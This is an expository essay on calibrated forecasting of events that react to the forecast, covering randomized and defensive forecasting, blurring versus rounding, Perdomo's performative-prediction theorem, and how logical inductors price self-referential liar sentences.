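The forecaster who chose randomly between 0.4 and 0.5 used very little randomness. A straight line between her errors, 0.15 at 0.4 and −0.10 at 0.5, crosses zero at 0.46, which is also her average forecast. In effect, she calculated 0.46 and randomly rounded it to a neighbouring tenth.

V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows a limit on what randomizing can achieve. The opponent sees the odds with which the forecaster will choose each forecast, but not the forecast she draws. He keeps the day dry if the forecast is more likely than not to be above 0.5, and otherwise makes it rain. If the possible forecasts always stay at least some fixed distance Δ apart, he can force an average error of at least 0.25Δ, either on the forecasts above 0.5 or on the others. To remove the error altogether, the forecaster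 has to keep making the grid of possible forecasts finer.

With steps of a tenth, her best strategy against him is to draw 0.5 or 0.6 with almost even odds. By tilting the odds very slightly, she effectively decides whether it rains. Suppose she makes it rain on 55% of days. It then rains on about 55% of the days she draws either number, so each forecast misses by 0.05. Since she uses each half the time, each adds 0.025, exactly V'yugin's bound, to her average error. Any other share of wet days would make one of the two errors larger. The two contributions total 0.05, the most that Foster and Hart's procedure allows on this grid, so neither side can improve.

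This limit hardly matters in practice. For a forecaster who uses whole percentages, V'yugin's bound is 0.0025, but her error can reach 0.5 if the opponent sees her random draw before acting.

But a nearly calibrated record doesn't mean her forecasts contain much information. Her average Brier penalty in this example is 0.25, the same as if she had announced 0.5 every day.

### Calibration without knowing the weather

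If a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, her calibration is poor evidence that she knows something. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) illustrates the problem with an even easier test, which compares only her average forecast with the overall share of wet days. She can pass it by forecasting 0 on the first day and the previous day's outcome on every later day, with 1 for rain and 0 for dry. After T days the two averages differ by at most 1/T. Against the contrarian, she forecasts 0 and it rains, then she forecasts 1 and it stays dry, and so on. She still passes the test, although every forecast is as wrong as it could be.

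This forecaster fails the stricter test of calibration, which checks days with a forecast of 0 separately from days with a forecast of 1. Forecast hedging passes it by keeping track of past results in a similar way. Foster and Hart say "backcasting" would be a better name, and Vovk and Shafer suggest calling such numbers "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters in a place where dry and wet days alternate. The first always gives a 0.5 chance of rain, the second is always exactly right, and the third gives 0.1 before dry days and 0.9 before wet ones. The first two are perfectly calibrated and the third isn't, although she clearly knows more than the first. The Brier score distinguishes all three. Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that this score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement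 measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast, so it is low if the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1, always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

An examiner could also ask for calibration on chosen subsets of days, such as every second day or every day after rain. The forecaster who always says 0.5 would fail at once. But Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that no test of this general kind can reliably detect an ignorant forecaster. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some random method that uses no knowledge of the weather also has at least a 95% chance of passing, on every sequence. The proof is again a minimax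 argument. If the opponent had to announce his odds first, the forecaster would know the true probabilities and could pass by stating them.

Foster and Vohra describe several ways around this result. With Lance Fortnow, Vohra designed a quick test in which some sequences encode a large number followed by its factors. An ignorant forecaster can pass only if she can factor such numbers efficiently, and much commercial encryption relies on that being hard. Other researchers compare forecasters with each other. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, a fairly simple test can identify her.

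Failing a calibration test is more informative than passing one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that between 1985 and 2005, optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, while pessimists gave a 70% chance to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. By contrast, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight reported in 2019 that, over 107,962 forecasts, events it gave a 10% chance happened 9% of the time. Foster and Hart think good records like this are unsurprising because calibration is so easy, though they don't suggest that these forecasters hedge deliberately.

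### What calibration is worth to a decision maker

Foster and Hart defend calibration with the example of a traveller who lands in a strange city and hears a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. The locals may know from experience what their forecaster means by 70%, but the traveller doesn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, she can take the number at face value.

Suppose a traveller rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella as a loss of 3 and getting soaked as a loss of 10, so she should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. On days with a calibrated forecast of 40%, leaving it behind would mean an average loss of 4, so she is right to take it. A traveller with different preferences can use the same forecasts with a different cutoff. Foster and Hart's 2026 paper proves the general result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if every decision maker with bounded gains and losses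 has "no regret" when following them. This means that if she acts as though the forecasts were true probabilities, then in the long run she could not have done noticeably better by consistently responding to some forecast in a different way.

A traveller can have no regret and still face higher costs than she would with perfect forecasts. If wet and dry days alternate and the forecast is always a 50% chance of rain, she carries her umbrella every day, at a cost of 3 a day. With perfect forecasts she would carry it every second day, at an average cost of 1.5 a day.

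Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were not calibrated. The buying team had learned to order more than the forecasts indicated. When a calibrated and much more accurate model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the buyers stopped doing this.

A decision maker who faces a reacting opponent also has to keep the random draw secret. If a bank regulator privately receives a randomly drawn forecast of a run and visibly prepares for one, depositors can infer the forecast from his preparations.

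## Limited precision: why blurring helps and rounding does not

A forecaster who can't hide her number from the contrarian may still be able to publish a correct one if the contrarian can't read it exactly. Blurring the number helps her, but rounding it does not. Blurring adds a small random error each time someone reads the number. Rounding replaces the number with the nearest point on a fixed grid, such as whole percentages.

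### Rounding leaves the jump

Suppose the forecaster rounds to the nearest tenth, which leaves her eleven possible announcements. The contrarian makes the event certain if she announces 0.4 or less and impossible if she announces 0.5 or more. All eleven announcements are therefore wrong by at least 0.5, far more than the 0.05 that rounding allows.

Having the contrarian round the forecast doesn't help. The contrarian then treats 0.44 as 0.4 and 0.46 as 0.5, so the event happens only if the forecast is below 0.45. The function f now jumps at 0.45 instead of 0.5, but it still crosses the diagonal without touching it.

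### Blurring turns the jump into a slope

Suppose the contrarian reads the forecast from a dial across the room, with an error equally likely to take any value between −d and d. The event happens if the reading is below a threshold t, which is 0.5 for the standard contrarian.

A forecast more than d below t makes the event certain, and one more than d above t makes it impossible. For a forecast p in between, the possible readings run from p − d to p + d, and the part of that range below t has length t + d − p. The event therefore has probability

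f(p) = (t + d − p)/(2d).

This function falls steadily from 1 to 0 and has no jump, so a self-consistent prediction exists. Setting f(p) = p gives

p = (t + d)/(1 + 2d).

For the standard contrarian this is 0.5 for any d, because a reading of 0.5 is equally likely to err in either direction. For a threshold of 0.8 and errors of up to 0.05, it is 0.773, because the readings then run from 0.723 to 0.823 and 77.3% of that range lies below 0.8.

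As reading errors get smaller, the correct forecast moves closer to the threshold and becomes harder to hit. This table again uses a threshold of 0.8, and its last column gives the event's true chance if the forecaster announces 0.001 more than the correct forecast.

| Largest reading error d | Self-consistent prediction | True chance after a forecast 0.001 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.773 | 0.763 |
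| 0.005 | 0.797 | 0.697 |
| 0.0005 | 0.7997 | 0 |

The errors don't have to be uniform, but they must vary continuously. Suppose the dial always reads either 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, with equal probability. With a threshold of 0.8, the event's chance is 1 for forecasts below 0.79, 0.5 for forecasts from 0.79 up to 0.81, and 0 for forecasts of 0.81 or more. The chance now falls in two smaller jumps instead of one large one, and no forecast matches the chance it produces.

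### The reader has to be the imprecise one

The forecaster can't produce the same effect by adding the error herself. Suppose she starts with 0.773, adds a random error of up to 0.05 in either direction, and publishes the result to a contrarian who reads it exactly and has a threshold of 0.8. The event does happen with probability 0.773, so her original number is right. But every number she could publish is wrong, because the event is certain if the published number is below the threshold and impossible if it is above. The error has to enter after publication but before the contrarian acts. Then she can publish exactly 0.773, and it is correct for everyone who doesn't know what number the contrarian read.

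If the forecaster rounds, she can even undo the benefit of blurring. Suppose she publishes only whole percentages and the contrarian's reading is always off by less than half a point. The contrarian can then recover her exact number by rounding its reading to the nearest whole percentage. She needs to publish in steps much smaller than the contrarian's reading error. With errors of up to 0.005 and only two decimal places, she must choose between 0.79, after which the event is certain, and 0.80, after which its chance is 0.5. With a third decimal place she can announce 0.797, and the true chance is then 0.8.

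### What a better instrument does

A contrarian that wants to prove the forecaster wrong has a reason to buy a more precise dial, or to average many readings from the old one. Averaging a hundred independent readings cuts the typical error to a tenth. A correct forecast still exists as long as some continuous error remains, but the forecaster has to know how large the error is to find it. If she keeps announcing 0.773 after the contrarian has reduced its largest error from 0.05 to 0.005, every reading falls below 0.8 and the event is certain to happen.

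Blurring fails against a reader that makes no errors, such as the two-line program, unless someone builds noise into its input. The program receives the forecast as a string of digits and compares it with 0.5, which a computer can do exactly, however many digits are published.

Institutions usually have no wish to prove a forecaster wrong, so they can blur their reactions on purpose. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 0.7, and one pupil's chance is 0.6 without a tutor and 0.8 with one. The school could instead hold a lottery for pupils with predictions between 0.65 and 0.75, with the chance of a tutor falling steadily from 1 to 0 across that range. A prediction of 0.7 would then give this pupil an even chance of a tutor, and so a 0.7 chance of graduating, as predicted. The lottery works even for help that the school can't divide into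 smaller amounts.

Foster and Hart give a further reason to randomize near a cutoff. The two actions are about equally good there, so choosing between them at random does little harm, and the decision maker learns what each action leads to.

### Blurring the test instead

Even if the contrarian sees the exact forecast, the test used to judge the forecaster can be imprecise. An ordinary calibration test evaluates days with a forecast of 29.99% separately from days with a forecast of 30.01%. Foster and Hart imagine 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, of which 10 were wet, and 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%, of which 80 were wet. The forecaster fails the ordinary test badly. But all 300 forecasts were close to 30%, and it rained on 90 days, exactly 30% of the total.

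Continuous calibration makes this pooling precise. The examiner sets up bins and divides each day among them, in shares that add up to 1 and change continuously with the forecast. A day with a forecast of 0.46 might count 40% towards a bin centred on 0.4 and 60% towards one centred on 0.5. For each bin, he averages the differences between outcome and forecast, weighting each day by its share in that bin. The forecaster is continuously calibrated if these averages, weighted by each bin's total share of the days, shrink to zero in the long run for every continuous way of dividing the days, whatever the weather.

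This standard allows no sharp boundary between bins, so the examiner can't separate forecasts just below 50% from forecasts just above it. Foster and Hart's forecaster, facing the contrarian, announces 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It rains only on the even days, so it rains half the time, and every forecast is very close to 50%.

That trick works only against the contrarian, but other methods work against every opponent. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008), Kakade and Foster constructed a deterministic method for "weak calibration", an earlier standard that limits how steeply the shares may change. Foster and Hart later gave a simpler proof for continuous calibration. A leak can't harm these methods, because they involve no random draw that must stay secret and their guarantee covers any weather, including weather that depends on the forecast.

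### Defensive forecasting

The methods belong to a family called defensive forecasting, in which each forecast serves to correct the errors of earlier ones. Perdomo and Recht introduce the idea with the easy test that compares only the average forecast with the share of wet days. The forecaster keeps a running total S of outcomes minus forecasts, with 1 for rain and 0 for dry. If today's forecast is p and the outcome is y, the square of the total becomes

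(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

She wants the middle term to be zero or negative whether or not it rains. If S is positive, she forecasts 1, so y − p can't be positive, and otherwise she forecasts 0, so y − p can't be negative. The last term is at most 1, so the square grows by at most 1 a day. After T days, S is at most √T in size, so the difference between the two averages shrinks towards zero. This rule amounts to repeating yesterday's weather.

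For continuous calibration, she replaces the single total with one for each forecast she might make:

S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ and yᵢ are the forecast and outcome on day i, and K(p, pᵢ) is a weight that changes continuously and is largest when pᵢ is close to p. If S(p) is zero for some p, she announces that p. If S is positive everywhere, she announces 1, and if it is negative everywhere, she announces 0. These are the only cases, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. In each case, today's error can't add to the past errors for similar forecasts.

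The forecaster who hedged between 0.4 and 0.5 had seen 3 more wet days than she predicted after her forecasts of 0.4, and 2 fewer after her forecasts of 0.5. Suppose each past day's weight falls linearly from 1 at its own forecast to 0 at a distance of 0.1. S(p) then falls from 3 at 0.4 to −2 at 0.5 and is zero at 0.46. For continuous calibration she can announce 0.46 to everyone, whereas the stricter test required her to round it at random to 0.4 or 0.5 and hide the result. Rain would then move the zero up to about 0.470, and a dry day would move it down to about 0.452.

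In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) arrived at this method by imagining a sceptic who bets against the forecaster at her own odds. If he stakes S(p) on rain after a forecast of p, he gains S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A sceptic who gets rich has shown that her forecasts are bad. If his stake must change continuously with her forecast, she can always announce a forecast at which he stakes nothing or cannot gain. Logical inductors, algorithms that price mathematical statements as a betting market would, restrict their traders to continuous rules for a similar reason.

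When Vovk and colleagues ran one version on 1,000 random digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on the share of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and rose again during the ones, pausing around 0.5.

Against the contrarian, the forecasts must approach 0.5, as they do for Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle. It still rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, but no observer who measures the forecasts with finite precision can detect this.

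### A fixed point in the forecaster's own records

With more than two outcomes, S(p) becomes a list of numbers and the forecaster can't look for a change of sign, so Foster and Hart use Brouwer's theorem. For three beaches, each possible forecast is a point in a triangle. Their rule moves each point by a step given by the past errors for similar forecasts, and if the step leads outside the triangle, it goes to the nearest point inside it. This rule is a continuous function from the triangle to itself, so the theorem guarantees that it leaves some forecast unmoved. If the forecaster announces that forecast, today's error can't add to the past errors, whichever beach people choose. The sum of her squared errors then grows by at most a fixed amount each day, and her average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t days.

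Grunberg and Modigliani applied the same theorem to the audience's reaction, which the forecaster rarely knows and which may have jumps. Foster and Hart apply it to the forecaster's own records. She knows these completely, and they vary continuously with the forecast because she chose continuous weights. The audience's reaction therefore doesn't need to be continuous.

If the reaction function f is continuous, the method also finds a self-consistent prediction, even if nobody knows f. Foster and Hart note that the outcomes after forecasts close to p then average about f(p). Calibration requires them to average about p, so most of the forecasts must be close to fixed points. The museum whose repeated corrections swung between 0 and 1 could use this method, because continuously calibrated forecasts would settle near 0.5.

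Finding fixed points in this way can take a very long time when there are many outcomes. Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that a fast method for weak calibration would also give a fast algorithm for computing approximate Nash equilibria, and they consider such an algorithm unlikely to exist. For yes-or-no events, the forecaster can find the zero of S(p) quickly by repeatedly halving an interval.

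### Private rounding by each reader

A public forecast that is only weakly calibrated can give each reader forecasts that are calibrated in the ordinary, stricter sense. Kakade and Foster have each reader round the public number at random and in private. If the public forecast is 0.8606 and a reader wants two decimal places, she uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. Over time, her private forecasts almost certainly have a small calibration error, even if the weather reacts to the public number, as long as it does not react to her private one.

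Although this is called rounding, it is a form of blurring, because the odds of rounding up or down change continuously with the public number. Ordinary rounding would always turn 0.8606 into 0.86, so an adversary choosing the weather could predict the result.

Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) shows that the connection is general. Blurring the sceptic's bets makes them continuous, and the deterministic method for continuous bets then yields a random method that works against bets with jumps. For yes-or-no events, the forecaster needs to choose randomly between at most two numbers.

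Kakade and Foster use private rounding to show how people could learn to play a game. A public forecaster predicts what all the players will do. Each player privately rounds the forecast and chooses the best reply to the rounded forecast. Best replies normally jump when a forecast crosses some threshold, but private rounding makes the chance of each action vary continuously with the public forecast. The forecasts must then usually be near a fixed point, and every fixed point is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

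### Perdomo's theorem

Perdomo turns defensive forecasting into a general theorem about predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a school predicts whether each pupil will graduate. Each pupil has features x, such as her grades, that the prediction doesn't affect. The school publishes a prediction p, and her chance of graduating may depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously. The school doesn't know this dependence and can only publish predictions and observe what happens.

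An examiner chooses k tests in advance. Each test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and the predictor passes it if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero. A test that equals 1 for everyone compares the average prediction with the graduation rate. A test that equals 1 for pupils with low grades and 0 for the rest makes the same comparison for those pupils. The tests must be continuous in p but can be discontinuous in x.

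The forecaster runs a defensive method on n pupils in turn, which gives her n prediction rules, one from each step. For each later pupil, she picks one of the n rules at random and publishes its prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on every test is at most

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n).

With ten tests and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.12 after 10,000 pupils and 0.012 after a million. Perdomo notes that the error can't shrink faster than 1/√n in general, since even an estimate of a fixed probability from independent cases improves only at that rate. So the forecaster needs little extra data to adapt to reactions, and her computing time is similar to that of ordinary machine learning. But the theorem assumes that later pupils react as the first n did.

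Almost all earlier results on retraining required reactions without jumps, which excluded a school with a cutoff. For the pupil in the tutoring example, suitable forecasts would be just below 0.7 half the time and just above it half the time. Half of all such pupils would then get a tutor, and 70% of the whole group would graduate. The forecasts would match the graduation rate, but only because they in effect assigned tutors by lottery without the school's knowledge.

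### What the contrarian does to the guarantee

Against the contrarian, suppose the forecaster announces 0.4999 half the time and 0.5001 the other half. The event happens after every 0.4999 and never after 0.5001. For a test c that looks only at the forecast, the average of c(p)(y − p) is

0.25005 × (c(0.4999) − c(0.5001)).

A test that equals 1 everywhere gives an error of zero, and the test c(p) = p gives an error of about 0.00005. The forecaster can make the error on any other continuous test as small as she likes by moving her two numbers close enough to 0.5. But the test "was the forecast below 0.5?" jumps from 1 to 0 between the two numbers, so it gives an error of 0.25 however close together they are.

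A continuous test can be almost as sharp. A test that falls from 1 at 0.4999 to 0 at 0.5001 also gives an error of 0.25, and the forecaster can pass it only by moving the two forecasts even closer together. Perdomo's examiner must choose his tests before he sees the forecasts, because for any given pair he could design a continuous test that they fail.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

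Perdomo's second result is that forecasts can pass all these tests and still be as inaccurate as possible. He uses the event whose true chance is 0.01 above the announced chance when the announcement is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 below it when the announcement is higher. The forecaster announces 0.5 half the time and a slightly higher number, 0.5 + α, the other half. Her average error on a test c is 0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)), which approaches zero as α shrinks if c is continuous.

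Her average Brier penalty is about 0.25, roughly the worst possible for this event. The outcomes also have a variance of about 0.25, so her forecasts explain none of the variation in them. In his introduction, Perdomo describes such forecasts as calibrated for all bounded tests, but he proves this only for tests that are continuous in the forecast. The test "was the forecast above 0.5?" is not continuous, and in this example it would detect an error of 0.005.

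Perdomo proves that if a forecaster passes suitable tests, no rival rule from a chosen class would have earned a noticeably lower penalty on the same outcomes. He calls such a forecaster performatively stable. But this comparison holds the outcomes fixed, and they would have been different if she had published forecasts from a rival rule, such as always announcing 0.

Against the contrarian, by contrast, 0.25 is the lowest penalty that any forecast can achieve. Forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001 are useless to someone who takes them at face value, but someone who knows the contrarian's rule can use them to work out every outcome in advance.

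### Acting on such forecasts

Foster and Hart argue that pooling similar forecasts doesn't make them less valuable for decisions, provided the decision maker also responds continuously, but many people don't. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, consider someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%. Half the forecasts are 50.01% and are always followed by a dry day, while the other half are 49.99% and are always followed by rain. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make them all 50% and perfectly calibrated. But with the original forecasts, this person carries an umbrella on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one.

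She can protect herself by blurring the forecast before she acts on it, for example by privately adding a random error of up to one percentage point in either direction. She then takes the umbrella with probability 0.505 on dry days and 0.495 on wet days, so she chooses correctly on 49.5% of days instead of none. A forecast of exactly 50% every day would have given her 50% at best.

Too little blurring leaves her exposed to tiny biases in the forecasts, and too much throws away information. Hartline and colleagues show that if perfectly calibrated forecasts lie at an average distance ε from the published ones, suitable noise limits the harm from miscalibration to a multiple of √ε. For ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, the amount of noise in the umbrella example.

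*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends this guarantee to comparisons with other ways of using the same forecasts. It proves that, for forecasts close to calibrated, a person who adds suitable noise and trusts the result does almost as well as she would with any other rule applied to the noisy forecasts. Without noise, she could do far better than by trusting the forecasts, because taking the umbrella whenever the forecast is below 50% would make her right every day. With noise of up to one percentage point, the same rule would make her right on only 50.5% of days.

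Hartline and colleagues also prove that no way of adjusting such forecasts afterwards can improve on the √ε limit in general. So even with the best possible continuous forecasts, the worst-case harm after T days shrinks no faster than 1/T^(1/3), which is 0.01 after a million days, ignoring constant factors. Methods designed directly for decision makers achieve about 1/√T, or 0.001 after a million days, but they rely on hidden random draws, so a forecaster who has to publish first can't use them.

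## Prices and probabilities for statements about themselves

The contrarian's rule can also be written as a sentence that people bet on: "The market's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents." A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and buyers make 60 cents a share, but at 50 cents or more it is false and sellers keep the full price.

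Suppose the traders know this, and together they want to buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one share at any other price. A price balances the market if the traders as a group want neither to buy nor to sell. No price does so here, because their combined order switches at 50 cents from buying one share to selling one and is never zero.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) constructed a market that prices such sentences. They restricted the traders rather than changing the sentence, which still compares the price with exactly 50 cents.

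### Betting on mathematics

They wanted to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, someone who has no time to calculate a distant digit of π should assign a 10% probability to it being a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. Arithmetic determines the digit, so the claim must have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

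A logical inductor is an algorithm that publishes prices for mathematical sentences every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. By definition, no efficient trader can exploit its prices. An efficient trader is a program that computes its order for day n in time polynomial in n. The trader exploits the prices if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited, across all outcomes consistent with the theorems proved so far.

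A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one. A market that kept offering trades like this would not be a logical inductor.

Because a program calculates the prices, a mathematical sentence can refer to them. For example, "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" is a claim about the program's output. Logicians construct such sentences with Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets sentences refer to themselves, as Kleene's method lets programs do.

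### Orders that change gradually

Each trader submits a rule that gives the number of shares it wants at every possible price, and the rule must be continuous. A trader that wants to buy below 50 cents and sell above it can change its order gradually instead of switching abruptly at 50. For example, trader A buys one share at 45 cents or less and sells one at 55 cents or more. In between, at a price of c cents, it orders (50 − c)/5 shares, where a negative number means a sale. Trader B buys 0.4 shares at any price.

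| Price in cents | A's order | B's order | Combined order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 48 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 52 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 55 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The market balances at 52 cents. If the shares are in the sentence "my price is below 50 cents", that price makes the sentence false, so A gains 20.8 cents and B loses 20.8 cents. A price can therefore balance the market without being correct. But B stops influencing the price once its losses use up its budget.

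With many sentences, a trader's order for one may depend on the prices of others, so the algorithm needs prices that balance all the orders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues find them with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. They define a function that takes any list of prices in dollars, adds to each price the number of shares the traders want, and replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. In the example, a price of $0.50 becomes $0.90, while a price of $0.52 stays the same. At a fixed point, the combined order for each sentence is either zero, a purchase at $1 or a sale at $0, and nobody can profit from buying at $1 or selling at $0. The theorem applies only to continuous functions, so the traders' rules have to be continuous.

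### One day of the algorithm

On day n, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first n programs from a fixed list that contains every efficient trader, and runs each one within a time limit to get its rule for the day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than its budget, however the undecided sentences turn out.
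3. It adds up all the copies' orders, giving the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The third trader's $2 copy, for example, has a weight of 1/32. With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. It tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the combined order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that prices with no possible gain exist, so the search eventually finds a list close enough to them.

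On day 10 the combined order can gain at most about a tenth of a cent, and over all days it gains less than $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies could too. The combined order includes a fixed fraction of that copy's trades and can lose at most $2 on the others, so it would also gain without limit. Since its total gain is less than $1, no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

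### The price of the liar sentence

For each day n, take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p", where p is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The paradox-resistance theorem states that the price on day n of that day's sentence approaches p as n grows.

Suppose p is 80 cents. One trader buys a share of the day's sentence if the price is 79 cents or less and nothing if it is 80 cents or more. Between those prices, the amount it buys falls linearly from one share to zero. It buys only when the price is below 80 cents, which makes the sentence true, so each share pays $1, for a profit of more than 20 cents. It limits its risk by holding at most one share at a time in sentences that the prover hasn't settled. If the price were 79 cents or less on infinitely many days, this trader's profit would grow without limit, which is impossible against a logical inductor. Similarly,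 a second trader, whose sales rise linearly from zero at 80 cents to one share at 81 cents, rules out prices that stay too high.

The same argument works for narrower ramps, so the price must converge to 80 cents. A trader may even halve the width of its ramp every day, because it can calculate that width quickly. So from some day on, the price on day n must be within 1/2ⁿ dollars of 80 cents.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely she thinks this claim is: "At 10 tomorrow morning, the scanner will find that you give this claim less than an 80% chance." If she becomes confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if she becomes confident that it is false, it becomes true. Her belief ends up so close to 80%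 that she can't tell which way the scan will come out.

### True or false every day, with no profit

The price on day n is a particular fraction, so the sentence is either true or false, and anyone who compares the exact price with 80 cents can tell which. Yet no efficient trader can profit, which may seem strange.

Suppose the price is slightly below 80 cents on 80% of days and slightly above on the rest. A trader that buys one share every day gains about 20 cents on four days out of five and loses about 80 cents on the other, so it breaks even. To make a profit, it needs to buy on days when the statement is true and sell on days when it is false.

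A trader with a ramp can do this, but only on a tiny scale. Suppose it orders 80 − c shares when the price is c cents, for prices between 79 and 81. If the price were always 79.9999 or 80.0001 cents, the trader would buy or sell 0.0001 shares a day and make an average daily profit of 0.0032 cents. Its total profit would reach a dollar in about 31,000 days and keep growing. The price therefore has to keep moving closer to 80 cents, which makes the trader's orders even smaller.

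Another theorem shows that if the share of true sentences settles down, it settles at 80%, and if it keeps swinging, it still comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. On days spaced so far apart that a fast program can check each result before the next such day, the share does converge to 80%.

As in continuous calibration, the escape blurs the test but not the contrarian's reading of the forecast. Here the traders carry out the test. A price of 80 cents never matches the truth value of the day's sentence, which is always 0 or 1. But the price of that sentence approaches $0 or $1 on later days, once the prover has worked out what the price was on day n.

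### Prices for statements about prices

A logical inductor also assigns accurate prices to most claims about its own current prices. The theorem about this appears in the 2016 paper under the name "introspection" and in the 2017 paper as "self-knowledge". It covers any series of sentences, one for each day, that a program can write down quickly. For each day's sentence, consider the claim that its price that day lies between a and b. Choose any margin δ that shrinks to zero over time and is quick to calculate. There is then an error ε, also shrinking to zero, such that:

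- If the price is between a + δ and b − δ, the claim has a price above 1 − ε.
- If the price is below a − δ or above b + δ, the claim has a price below ε.

Suppose the margin is one cent and the claim is that a sentence's price is between 70 and 80 cents. If the price is 72 cents, the claim costs nearly $1, and if it is 60 cents, the claim costs almost nothing. If the price is 70.5 cents, which is within one cent of 70, the theorem guarantees nothing about the claim's price that day. A smaller margin shrinks the uncertain zone around each end of the range but never eliminates it.

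The theorem needs this margin because of the liar sentence. The claim "today's price of the liar sentence is below 80 cents" is the liar sentence itself, so its price is about 80 cents, which is near neither $0 nor $1. The theorem allows this because the actual price is inside the margin. Without the margin, the market would have to price the sentence near $1 when its price was below 80 cents and near $0 otherwise, which is impossible. The market can still put a price of nearly $1 on the claim that the liar sentence costs between 79 and 81 cents.

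A similar limit applies to beliefs about future prices. If a reasoner trusts her own future judgement and learns that she will later give a claim a probability above 95%, she should give it at least 95% now. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors in which a ramp replaces the sharp condition "above 95%". A sharp condition would be a mistake for a sentence such as "my price next year will be below 50 cents". If the reasoner learns that next year's price will be exactly 50 cents, she knows that the sentence is false and should give it almost no chance, even though the market will price it at 50 cents. If she learns only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, she should give the sentence about an even chance.

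### An earlier probabilistic truth predicate

Three years before the logical inductor, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a related way for a formal system to assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough to construct liar sentences can't define truth for its own sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation where both groups did this work, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

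The system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ in its language, and the language also has a symbol for P. The probabilities must be coherent, which means that for some weighted collection of possible worlds, each making every sentence either true or false, P(φ) is always the share of the total weight on worlds where φ is true. A contradiction has probability 0, because no world makes it true.

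*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, a guide to the draft, uses a liar sentence to show that we cannot also require the system to be certain of every true claim that P(φ) lies in some range, and certain that every false one is false. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.3". If P(G) is below 0.3, the requirement makes the system certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the requirement makes the system certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0. Both cases are contradictory.

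The 2013 draft weakens the requirement to this: if a < P(φ) < b, then the system is certain that a < P(φ) < b. The two inequalities are strict, so the system needs to be certain only of open intervals, which leave out their endpoints. The argument then runs as follows:

- If P(G) were 0.2, it would lie strictly between −1 and 0.3. The system would be certain that P(G) is below 0.3, and P(G) would be 1.
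- If P(G) were 0.4, it would lie strictly between 0.3 and 1. The system would be certain that P(G) is above 0.3, and P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.3, it is neither strictly below 0.3 nor strictly above it, so the system doesn't have to be certain of either claim.

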